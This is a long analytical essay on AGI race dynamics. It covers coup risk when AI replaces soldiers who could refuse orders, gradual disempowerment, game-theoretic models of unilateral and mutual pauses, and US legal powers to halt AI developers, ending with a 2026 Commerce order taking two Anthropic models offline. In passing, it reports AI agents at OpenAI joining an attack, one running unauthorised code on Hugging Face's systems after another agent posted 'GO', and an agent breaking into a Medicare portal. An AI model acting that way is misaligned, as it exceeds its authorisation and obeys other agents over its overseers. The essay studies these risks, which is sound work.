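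An unlawful order is more likely to be carried out when fewer people can refuse it. Suppose the order has to pass through ten officers, each with an 80% chance of obeying, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If AI that always obeys replaces seven of them, the chance rises to 0.8^3, or about 51%. Real officers watch one another and tend to obey or refuse together, so the exact figures are only illustrative, but replacing any officer still removes someone who might stop the plotters. The American plan to hand automated military tasks over to AI permanently would leave fewer such people as a side effect of saving labour.

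Developers could also train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, but the agents at OpenAI are not an encouraging precedent. Some declined to take part in the attack and said why, but Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board once the attack was under way quickly joined it. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent, which had no authority over it, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. These were research models with reduced safeguards, and a product for the armed forces would presumably be trained more carefully. However, the people ordering that training might include those the refusals are meant to stop.

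For now, the need for physical force limits what a small group with AGI could do. AGI does cognitive work, but a coup also requires people to hold places such as the airport and the parliament building. As long as those people are human soldiers, they can abandon their posts. A faction could use AGI to identify disloyal officers and plan around them, but it would still need troops. The danger grows as armed forces buy weapons that need fewer people. Courts, the legislature and separate branches of the military can reduce it if each has capable AI systems of its own, since no group would then have an exclusive advantage.

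All this affects how much a controlled AGI is worth to a state. In the illustrative example, continuing was worth 8 and stopping alone was worth −13. The state valued its own AGI at 100, assuming it would keep control of it. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-four chance that a company or faction ends up in control, and that the state values this outcome at zero. Its own AGI is then worth only 75, and continuing is worth 0.8 × (0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 20) − 0.2 × 200, which is −2. This is a loss, but a smaller one than from stopping alone. The state would prefer to stop alone only if the value of its own AGI fell below 47.5.

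The officials who decide whether to slow AGI development may personally gain from a shift in power that weakens the state. A president who expects to lead the faction that takes control will count its victory as a benefit, and a minister who expects a seat on the AGI company's board will see the company's victory the same way. AGI can therefore put the constitutional order at risk without anyone in the cabinet seeing a reason to slow down.

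### When the state no longer needs its people

A state could stop serving its people without anyone seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions have served people partly because the institutions needed them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does the work more cheaply, employers and agencies will replace people, each for its own good reasons. As the need for people gradually disappears, they will lose much of their ability to influence the government.

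AGI could make a state too strong or too weak. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) analyse this problem using Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that free societies live in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to restrain the state. A state that outgrows society becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that can watch and control everyone, while one outgrown by society or private groups becomes an "absent Leviathan" that can no longer govern. The corridor is narrow because liberty requires state and society to stay roughly in balance while both change.

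Bullock and colleagues think AGI could upset that balance at three levels of government. Individual officials now exercise discretion. A benefits clerk, for example, may overlook a missed deadline when a family is about to lose its home. A system that applies the rule identically to everyone removes both this discretion and the people who could object to a cruel rule. Agencies could turn from hierarchies of people into connected software that a few people at the top could redirect at once. Feedback between citizens and government might also change, since a state with good enough surveillance can find out what people think without giving them a vote.

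A government's dependence on its people is easiest to measure through tax. In the average OECD country, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of tax revenue, and most of that half comes from work. In an invented economy with similar proportions, workers receive 180 of the 300 produced each year and owners of capital receive 120. The state collects 100 in taxes, with 50 from work, 20 from capital income and 30 from spending.

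If AI reduces labour income by 30%, or 54, and taxes on work fall in proportion, those taxes bring in 35 instead of 50. With nothing else changed, the state has 85 to pay for what used to cost 100. The loss could be larger, because income taxes are usually progressive and people who earn less also spend less.

Employers would replace workers only if it saved money, and those savings would go to somebody. New taxes on capital are the obvious way to close the gap, and the table gives the rate required. The old rate in the example is about 17%. The last column assumes that the state also pays workers half of their lost wages, which adds 27 to its spending. Revenue from consumption taxes stays at 30 throughout.

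| Where the 54 goes | Revenue at old tax rates | Capital tax rate needed | Rate needed with support for workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad | 85 | 29% | 52% |
| To owners at home | 94 | 20% | 36% |
| To owners at home, who gain a further 60 from growth | 104 | 15% | 26% |

On these figures, the objection is strong for a country whose own firms collect the profits. With enough growth, such a country could support its displaced workers at a tax rate that many governments would consider moderate. A country that pays foreign companies for AI is in much more trouble, because it cannot tax the income that replaced its wages. It would need to tax its remaining capital at 52%, and some of that capital would leave. Few countries have a leading developer, so most should expect to be closer to the top row than to the bottom one.

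Even a state that raises enough revenue will answer to different people. In the middle row, with support for workers, owners of capital supply 49% of revenue, up from 20%, and those owners may include a few AI companies that the government cannot risk offending. Political scientists have long made a related argument about oil states, whose rulers can live on export earnings and so need their citizens' consent less. Norway is the standard counterexample, because it already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it kept them. A country that sets its rules for sharing AI profits while workers still have bargaining power may do equally well.

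China's plans for early warning in public security fit the despotic direction, and a government that needs fewer soldiers and taxpayers has fewer people to fear. But present evidence also points towards the absent Leviathan, because governments respond slowly. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal did so at around four or five in the morning. When OpenAI finally reported the break-in, its email went unread in a public inbox for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on the fifth day, and the prime minister's office heard of it on the ninth. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which a model identified fraudulent firms for a tax department, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The department still acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for handling the model's warnings.

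This sluggishness is also the basis of the best objection to the idea of gradual disempowerment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adapt slowly whatever the technology can do. Bullock and colleagues accept much of this. They mention old computer systems, a shortage of skilled staff, public distrust and employers who forbid AI tools, though their examples come from the weaker models of 2024 and early 2025. If the change takes decades, voters will have time to demand new tax laws and governments to write them.

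A drawback of slow change is that it seldom looks like an emergency. If labour income fell by 30% over twenty years, or about 1.8% a year, the state in the example would lose less than 1% of its revenue in the first year. A finance minister would cover that loss by borrowing a little or postponing a road project. The government would never face a single moment when it had to choose between depending on its citizens and depending on the owners of AI.

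## Why a state that stops alone expects to lose

A government that takes these dangers seriously has good reason to want AGI development stopped everywhere. But it can order a stop only at home, and the effect depends on how its rivals respond. Researchers usually study such problems with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do. They look for stable outcomes (Nash equilibria), in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

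### Two countries and one winner

Abraham and colleagues use a deliberately simple model. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and receive A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both make the same choice, each has a one-half chance of developing it. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both also suffer a harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

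A country that accelerates while its rival holds back therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average, at a cost of c. If the gain is larger than the cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. If the cost is larger, they are in a coordination game, where each country wants to do whatever the other does, so both accelerating and both holding back are stable outcomes.

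Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. The gain is then 0.25 × 80, or 20. The table gives one country's expected payoff at two levels of cost.

| | c = 10 (prisoner's dilemma) | c = 30 (coordination game) |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| It keeps to the baseline alone | 30 | 10 |

In both columns, a country whose rival accelerates loses 20 by holding back. It would lose the same 20 even if c were a thousand, because its rival's acceleration does it the same harm whether or not it accelerates too. Abraham and colleagues find that in every version of their model, a country accelerates if it expects its rival to.

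This result depends on the assumption that one hasty country creates as much danger as two. The researchers acknowledge that two might create more. In the example, a country would do better by holding back alone if the second hasty country added more than 20 to the cost.

The baseline strategy is also much milder than a halt, since a country that follows it is still trying to build AGI and may win. If a country stopped completely, x would be zero, and the loss from stopping alone would double to 40.

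Countries can revise their plans, so the researchers also let them choose again in each of many rounds. In most repeated games, players can keep each other honest by threatening to retaliate later. AGI weakens that threat because its arrival ends the game, and nobody can punish a country that has already won. Suppose both countries promise to keep to the baseline and, if either breaks the promise, both accelerate from then on. If they earn nothing along the way, restraint holds as long as

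c > (chance that AGI arrives in a given round) × (0.5 − x)(A − B).

With c at 10 and the gain at 20, the chance that AGI arrives within a round must be below 50% for restraint to last. A country that cheats gets 70 if AGI arrives before the other side reacts and 50 if it does not, compared with 60 for keeping its promise. A round is in effect the time a country needs to detect a breach and respond, so restraint can last even in a prisoner's dilemma if AGI is some way off and rivals notice cheating quickly.

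In the model, the chance of AGI is the same in every round, which the researchers list as a simplification. If the chance rises as AGI gets closer, an agreement that held for years could collapse shortly before AGI arrives. Profits earned along the way also matter, and they matter most when AGI is very distant. Restraint then lasts if two careful countries earn more than two hasty ones.

### How much a state must fear losing control

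Roussel and colleagues allow for two things that the RAND model leaves out. One country may start ahead, and a country that pauses alone makes the world somewhat safer. Their paper is a preprint that has not yet gone through peer review. The model has five quantities:

- Δ is the capability gap, or how far the leader is ahead. It is zero at parity.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
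- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the value of a safe win. Both states pay it, whoever built the system.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less the result depends on who is ahead or who hurries.
- s is the safety level, or the probability that the winner's system stays under control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

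When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races against a pausing rival gains speed in proportion to the safety it gives up. Its odds of winning are multiplied by e^b, where b = (1 − s)/σ. If the rival's safety level is s′, a state can expect

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C].

Comparing this payoff for pausing and for racing gives two thresholds. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, so q is 0.5 at parity.

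- A state joins a mutual pause if C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−b)) × q − 1.
- It pauses alone if C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^b − 1) × q − 1.

Roussel and colleagues plot these thresholds but do not list their values, so the figures here are calculated from their formulas. For two equal states with W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, b is 1.5. The threshold for joining a mutual pause is then 6.6667 × 0.7769 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.59. The threshold for pausing alone is 5.6667 × 3.4817 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.86.

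A government will therefore join a pause only if it thinks uncontrolled superintelligence is more than one and a half times as bad as a safe win is good. It will pause alone only if it thinks uncontrolled superintelligence is almost nine times as bad. Between those values, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. The table shows one state's expected payoffs at three values of C, using Roussel and colleagues' names for the situations.

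| Cost of lost control | Both pause | It races alone | Both race | It pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 ("Preemption") | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| C = 5 ("Trust") | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| C = 10 ("Safe Harmony") | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

The threshold for pausing alone is so high because a lone pause cuts the state's chance of winning from 50% to 18% but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%. The risk falls so little because the rival now wins 82% of the time and is as careless as before.

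Both thresholds fall if the winner's advantage is smaller or if luck plays a larger part. In the last two rows below, one state has a lead of Δ = 0.2, so it would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice.

| Situation | Joins a mutual pause if C is at least | Pauses alone if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
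| Equal states, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| The leader, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 0 | 1.35 |
| The laggard, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.56 | 16.38 |

With σ at 0.2, a state that pauses alone still wins 32% of the time, and the risk falls to about 10%. The hypothetical state in the opening illustration valued its own AGI at 100, a rival's at 20 and uncontrolled AGI at −200, so W = 0.8 and C = 2. With σ at 0.1, its C is above the threshold for joining a pause (1.07) but below the threshold for beginning one (6.89), so it would join a pause but would not begin one.

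The leader is the main exception to the rule that stopping alone loses. If C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses while the laggard races, which the researchers call "Subversion". The leader can accept this because it still wins 62% of the time.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar argument for racing in 2024. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", since a country that is far ahead can use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China would not attack before the United States got that far ahead. He also assumes the United States would choose to do this, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned. His plan requires a large lead, which a country can get only by first racing successfully.

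### What the thresholds depend on

The most serious problem with these thresholds is that a "moratorium" in this model is closer to careful development than to a ban. A state that pauses keeps working towards superintelligence with perfect safety and may get there first, so the moratorium still ends with a winner.

A real halt changes the result. Suppose W is 1 and one of two equal states stops for good. Its rival is then certain to win and takes the same 15% risk, so the halted state can expect −0.15C. If it had kept racing, it could have expected 0.425 − 0.15C. Halting lowers its expected payoff by 0.425 however large C is, so the model's payoffs never justify a true unilateral halt. This agrees with the RAND result.

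The invented state is willing to join a pause in this model because a joint pause gives it an even chance of its own safe system or its rival's, which is worth 60 on average. In the opening illustration, a joint halt meant no AGI and was worth only 50, so the state preferred to carry on if its rival stopped.

The 15% risk from racing is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on expert surveys. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. Median estimates for extinction are nearer 5%. Opinions about the total danger are little guide to how much of it comes from racing, yet the model assigns all of it to racing and none to pausing.

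Changing the figure has a surprising effect, as these thresholds for equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 show.

| Risk from racing | Joins a mutual pause if C is at least | Pauses alone if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.93 | 5.16 |
| 15% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 21.27 |

A more dangerous race makes states more willing to pause together but much less willing to pause alone. This is because, in the model, giving up safety always increases speed, so the most reckless rival is also the fastest. That assumption is reasonable if the danger comes from skipping tests, but if it comes from the technology itself, recklessness adds no speed. Raising the risk to 30% without changing the speed advantage would lower the threshold for pausing alone to about 3.1.

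Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, however, one state always wins, and a higher σ only makes the odds more even. The model therefore cannot represent a government that suspects superintelligence is impossible and there is nothing to win.

The researchers acknowledge other limits to their model. It treats each state as a single actor, whereas an American president has to think about the next election as well as the country's long-term interest. It also assumes that the race happens once and ends with one winner, though a loser might carry on and build a second, less safe system. The model has only two players, and the researchers expect that adding more would leave fewer cases in which pausing is rational. Rendall and colleagues explain why the number of players matters with what philosophers call the unilateralist's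 curse: when many actors can each take a dangerous step, the least cautious one decides for everyone. If ten developers each had a one-in-ten chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65%.

The model predicts what a state would do at a given C, but it does not estimate C for any real government. Roussel and colleagues argue that C is rising. They cite the 30,000 signatures on the open letter of 2023, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the national safety institutes that followed. These are signs of real concern, but signing a declaration commits a government to little, so it could sign with C far below any of the thresholds. Two of the seven researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter. In January 2026, the US Department of War judged that slowness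 is riskier than imperfect alignment. That judgement is better evidence of how officials weigh the two risks, and it suggests a low C.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Both models can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, which the RAND researchers call a coordination game. Katzke and Futerman see only a trust dilemma. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and they assume that states care most about survival.

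Such a state may still build a system that could kill everyone. In one example, the United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build the system if the United States does not, and it considers Chinese dominance exactly as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, because building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome, compared with 20% if it holds back. It would hold back if the chance of China going ahead fell below 10%.

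Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. A purely defensive state gains nothing by racing against a rival that has stopped, because nobody is threatening it, and it would take on the risk of losing control.

But governments also want growth, scientific progress and influence from AI, and this makes a prisoner's dilemma much more likely. Suppose a state's rival has stopped, and the disaster of losing control has a value of zero. With a 90% chance of keeping control, the state gains by racing if its own superintelligence is worth more than about 1.11 times (1/0.9) as much as peace without one. Many governments would probably expect more than an 11% improvement. If disaster is ten times as bad as peace is good, the threshold rises to 2.2, and it rises further if the chance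 of losing control is above 10%. The disagreement therefore depends on how much governments hope to gain and how much they fear. Showing that a race is dangerous does not settle it, because racing is also dangerous in a prisoner's dilemma.

The trust a state needs varies in the same way. On Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so they conclude that even imperfect verification could be enough. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, with equal states, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the required chance is about 20% when C is 5 but 79% when C is 2. A moderately worried government would therefore need much more confidence in its rival than a badly frightened one, which could rely on rough checks.

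### Whether anyone is racing

All these calculations of what a state would lose by stopping alone assume that its rival continues at full speed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, relying partly on the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have better information than the public and profit from policies aimed at a foreign threat. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the US government has consistently acted as if it were in a race, because it has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing exports of Nvidia's H200 to China under certain conditions.

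Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made a similar case a year earlier in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that developers published the weights of many frontier models. They thought a real race would have ended most of this.

These are good reasons to doubt that either government is treating superintelligence as a wartime project. They are weaker evidence that a country could safely stop alone, because it would lose ground to any rival that kept going, even one that wasn't racing. China's State Council wants AI agents throughout the economy, and Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, so Chinese development would probably continue if American development stopped. A country would lose less ground in a short pause if its rival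 wasn't racing. With a year's lead, it could stop for three months and still be well ahead, but it could not stop for five years.

A rival's likely response matters at least as much as its current actions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its risks. For example, if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems. They also lower the value of racing alone to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser.

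Racing and holding back are now both worth 3 to a state if its rival holds back. If the rival races, racing is still better, worth 1 rather than 0. So these payoffs give a state no reason to stop if its choice has no effect on its rival.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state's choice affects its rival's, because a country that races convinces others that they must race too. Suppose the rival is 90% likely to race if the state races. On their payoffs, the state does better by holding back if this lowers the likelihood to less than 60%. They warn readers to rely only on the order of the numbers, but the form of the argument is sound, because a halt can benefit the state if it changes the rival's mind often enough. Nobody has good evidence on how often it would. Although they criticize racing, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is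 certain to race regardless, which is the situation that opponents of a lone halt fear most.

### What the winner would win

How much a state risks by stopping alone also depends on how badly the loser of the race would fare. Supporters of racing usually expect the first country with AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every other country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this for several reasons.

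A small lead in AI might not be enough to overpower a rival. If AI improves in many small steps, a country at step 30 may be able to overpower one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Three American developers released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, which suggests that leads are short, at least among those firms. A leader would also need large numbers of drones and other weapons to turn better software into military strength, and factories cannot expand as quickly as software can improve.

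A country that falls behind can catch up by training its own model on the leading model's outputs or by stealing its weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies generally reached level two or three in 2025, while keeping out the best-resourced states requires level five. In July 2026, OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents inside its research systems, which suggests that this weakness was still serious. The trailing country could also sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

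The best reply comes from the dominance doctrine, which holds that a small lead grows faster than anyone can copy it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible, but answer that such fast progress would also make loss of control more likely, and if that happened, no country would have the advantage. They do not consider any of their arguments conclusive, since AI could also help companies defend against theft.

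If they are right, stopping alone becomes much easier to justify. If W is 0.3 instead of 1, the states are equal, and σ is 0.1, a state would join a mutual pause at any C and would pause alone once C reached 1.96. The careful kind of pause that still lets the state win would then suit a government with only moderate fears.

Nuclear weapons may also limit what a winner could do. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes conflicting views on many of the effects of a race, but in it the political scientist James Fearon argues strongly that nuclear deterrence would survive. According to the editors' introduction, he thinks AGI would provide neither a reliable first strike that disarmed a nuclear rival nor a perfect defence against retaliation. The attacker could never test such a complex plan under real conditions. The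 defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its command systems off outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb.

A first strike has to be almost perfect. If an attacker must destroy 20 hidden submarines and missile launchers and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, there is still an 18% chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can destroy several cities. So even a country with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological or chemical weapons and turn societies against themselves.

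He asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair objection to anyone who is certain that deterrence would hold against superintelligence. It is weaker for AGI at roughly human level, where decoys and the lack of any rehearsal would still be serious obstacles.

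W is probably below 1 for the United States and China, because the loser would keep its nuclear weapons and therefore its independence. It could still become poorer and weaker in every other respect. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally lack this protection.

But governments will act on what they believe the winner's advantage to be. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that a leader who merely fears a disarming strike might attack first to prevent it. Similarly, officials who believe the winner takes everything will refuse to stop alone, even if Fearon is right and they could safely come second.

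### Whether a faster race could be safer

In her own essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps disputes the usual assumption that states race even though racing makes the world more dangerous. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when no state knows how far its rivals have got or what they intend. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If states developed AGI quickly and fairly openly, the uncertain period before it arrives would be shorter.

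Kreps also expects AGI to help. She imagines governments using it to simulate a crisis and see how a rival might interpret a blockade or sanctions. If several governments ran comparable simulations, they might agree on the likely consequences of a move even if they still distrusted one another.

Her argument depends on openness as much as on speed. She assumes that governments can observe published test results and the scale of each other's training runs. She concedes that openness is also a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may be at a disadvantage. A race gives states more reason to hide their progress, so acceleration could easily prolong the uncertainty she wants to end.

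Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because competitors neglect safety to stay ahead. He observes that AI companies now give outside testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months. He admits that some of the change may come from more efficient testing. He adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors do.

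Kreps and Brundage also expect very different timetables. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, in which case accelerating could shorten a long and dangerous wait. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the wait will be short anyway, and accelerating would save little time and leave less for safety work.

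Kreps makes a good case that uncertainty about rivals is dangerous, but acceleration is only one way to reduce it. She suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring data centres' energy use. States could use the same methods to check that a rival had slowed down, so a government that could monitor its rivals this way would no longer need to accelerate to reduce its uncertainty.

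## What governments can do to stop a developer, and what they did in 2026

To stop AGI development at home, a government would have to act against private companies, and in most countries it would need a law allowing it to do so. It could try to prevent a company from training a more capable model, releasing one it has already trained, or serving customers abroad. Only an order against training would be a halt in the sense used here, and American law gives a president very little authority to issue such an order.

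### What American law allows

An American president needs authority from the Constitution or from Congress to act against a company. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. President Truman expected a strike to cut off steel during the Korean War, so he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's mills. The companies sued. Less than two months after the seizure, the Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to order it. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and decided against it.

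Courts still use a test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and smallest when he acts against its wishes. An order to close an AI laboratory would therefore need support from an existing statute, and Congress wrote most of the possible ones for other purposes. But Truman's government kept control of the mills for most of the case. An order that a court later strikes down can still stop a company for weeks, a long time in a fast-moving industry.

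*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), reviews the legal powers that could be used to regulate frontier AI. It finds that together they do not amount to a licensing system, though several could serve part of that purpose. The table compares the main ones with a new statute. The speeds are rough estimates, except for export controls, where the figure comes from the events of June 2026.

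| Power | Training | Release at home | Foreign access | Speed | Weakness in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Only through chips and foreign staff | No | Yes | Hours | Remote use may not be an export |
| Emergency economic powers | Only where foreigners are involved | No | Yes | Days | Exemption for information |
| Defense Production Act | Possibly | Doubtful | Doubtful | Weeks | No precedent for stopping production |
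| Procurement terms | Contractors only | Contractors only | Contractors only | Months | Needs a link to efficient purchasing |
| New statute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Months or years | Free speech |

Export controls are the fastest tool. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses need a licence to leave the country. It normally makes rules by publishing a proposal and inviting comments, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. BIS sent Nvidia one in August 2022, restricting sales of certain chips to China and Russia. But after BIS published a broader rule that October, Nvidia altered its chips to comply and sold the new versions to China, and BIS took a year to ban those as well.

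The law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Export controls could slow training mainly through this rule, because the laboratories employ many foreign researchers. Otherwise, the controls do not apply to an American company that trains a model at home. They also exempt most published software, so they generally cannot prevent a developer from publishing open weights.

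BIS could try to narrow that exemption, but it would face a First Amendment challenge. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place. LawAI thinks a ban on publishing weights might be more likely to survive in court, because people cannot read weights, which only tell a computer what to do.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets a president who has declared a national emergency regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The emergency must come at least in large part from abroad. A president could use the act to bar American laboratories from selling subscriptions overseas until their models pass a safety evaluation. The Biden administration used the act to propose identity checks on foreigners who rent American cloud computers. The act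 does not cover purely domestic training. Congress also exempted "informational materials", and it is unclear whether a court would count a model's weights among them.

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, reaches further into domestic industry. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* describes it as a collection of separate authorities, some narrow and some potentially broad, rather than the power to commandeer companies that many people imagine. The original act let the president requisition property, but Truman's lawyers considered that power too slow for the steel dispute, and Congress later let it lapse. The surviving parts allow the president to require companies to fill certain contracts before others and to allocate scarce materials, services and facilities.

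LawAI suggests that the government could use these powers against dangerous training by allocating chips only to companies that meet its safety conditions, or by ordering companies that don't meet them to prioritize other work. Either would be an extraordinarily aggressive use of the act. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the pandemic officials used the act as Congress intended, to increase production of masks and ventilators. When the Biden administration relied on it to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests, critics objected that a law about production cannot support restrictions. According to the survey, that argument is weak. A judge might find it stronger against an order that stopped a company's work. The last renewal recorded in the survey ran only to September 2025, so any new order would depend on Congress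 having extended the act since then.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president, in a war or national emergency, shut down or take over devices that emit radio waves and could serve as navigational aids. A lawyer could stretch this to cover data centres, but LawAI reports that no president has ever used the provision and thinks one is unlikely to use it for AI.

As a customer, the government can also impose safety terms on developers. Presidents have wide freedom to attach conditions to federal contracts, because courts require only a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing. LawAI believes that safety terms in all federal AI contracts would probably survive a challenge. Such terms could even forbid contractors to publish advanced models that nobody has reviewed. A developer can avoid the terms by giving up federal business, unless the government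 also forbids its other contractors to deal with that developer. LawAI calls such a ban novel and aggressive but expects it would hold up in court.

The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has already required companies in several settlements to delete models they had developed with illegally collected data. But it works through investigations and lawsuits, so it is poorly suited to stopping a training run that will finish in three months.

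Congress could do much more than any of these agencies. It could ban training runs above a compute threshold and authorise an agency to inspect data centres. A president enforcing such a law would be in the strongest of Jackson's three positions, and the remaining legal risk would be the First Amendment. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that a law making AI research secret would be a classic prior restraint, and that limits on open release or online access to a running model would also be prior restraints. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. A ban on very large training runs should be easier to defend than a ban on publishing research, because it restricts how a company uses its computers but not what its scientists publish.

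### How Commerce took two models offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

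Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government had never before enforced export controls against access to an AI model. The shutdown was worldwide partly because of how Anthropic signs up its customers. A company that checked customers' passports could have kept serving Americans under the same letter.

The legal basis became clearer when Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that it is an "is informed" letter based on two provisions. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other is a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The regulation fits badly because Commerce had restricted access for all non-Americans, so even a Canadian teacher using Fable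 to plan a lesson needed a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) adds that Commerce uses such letters fairly regularly, but normally for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers.

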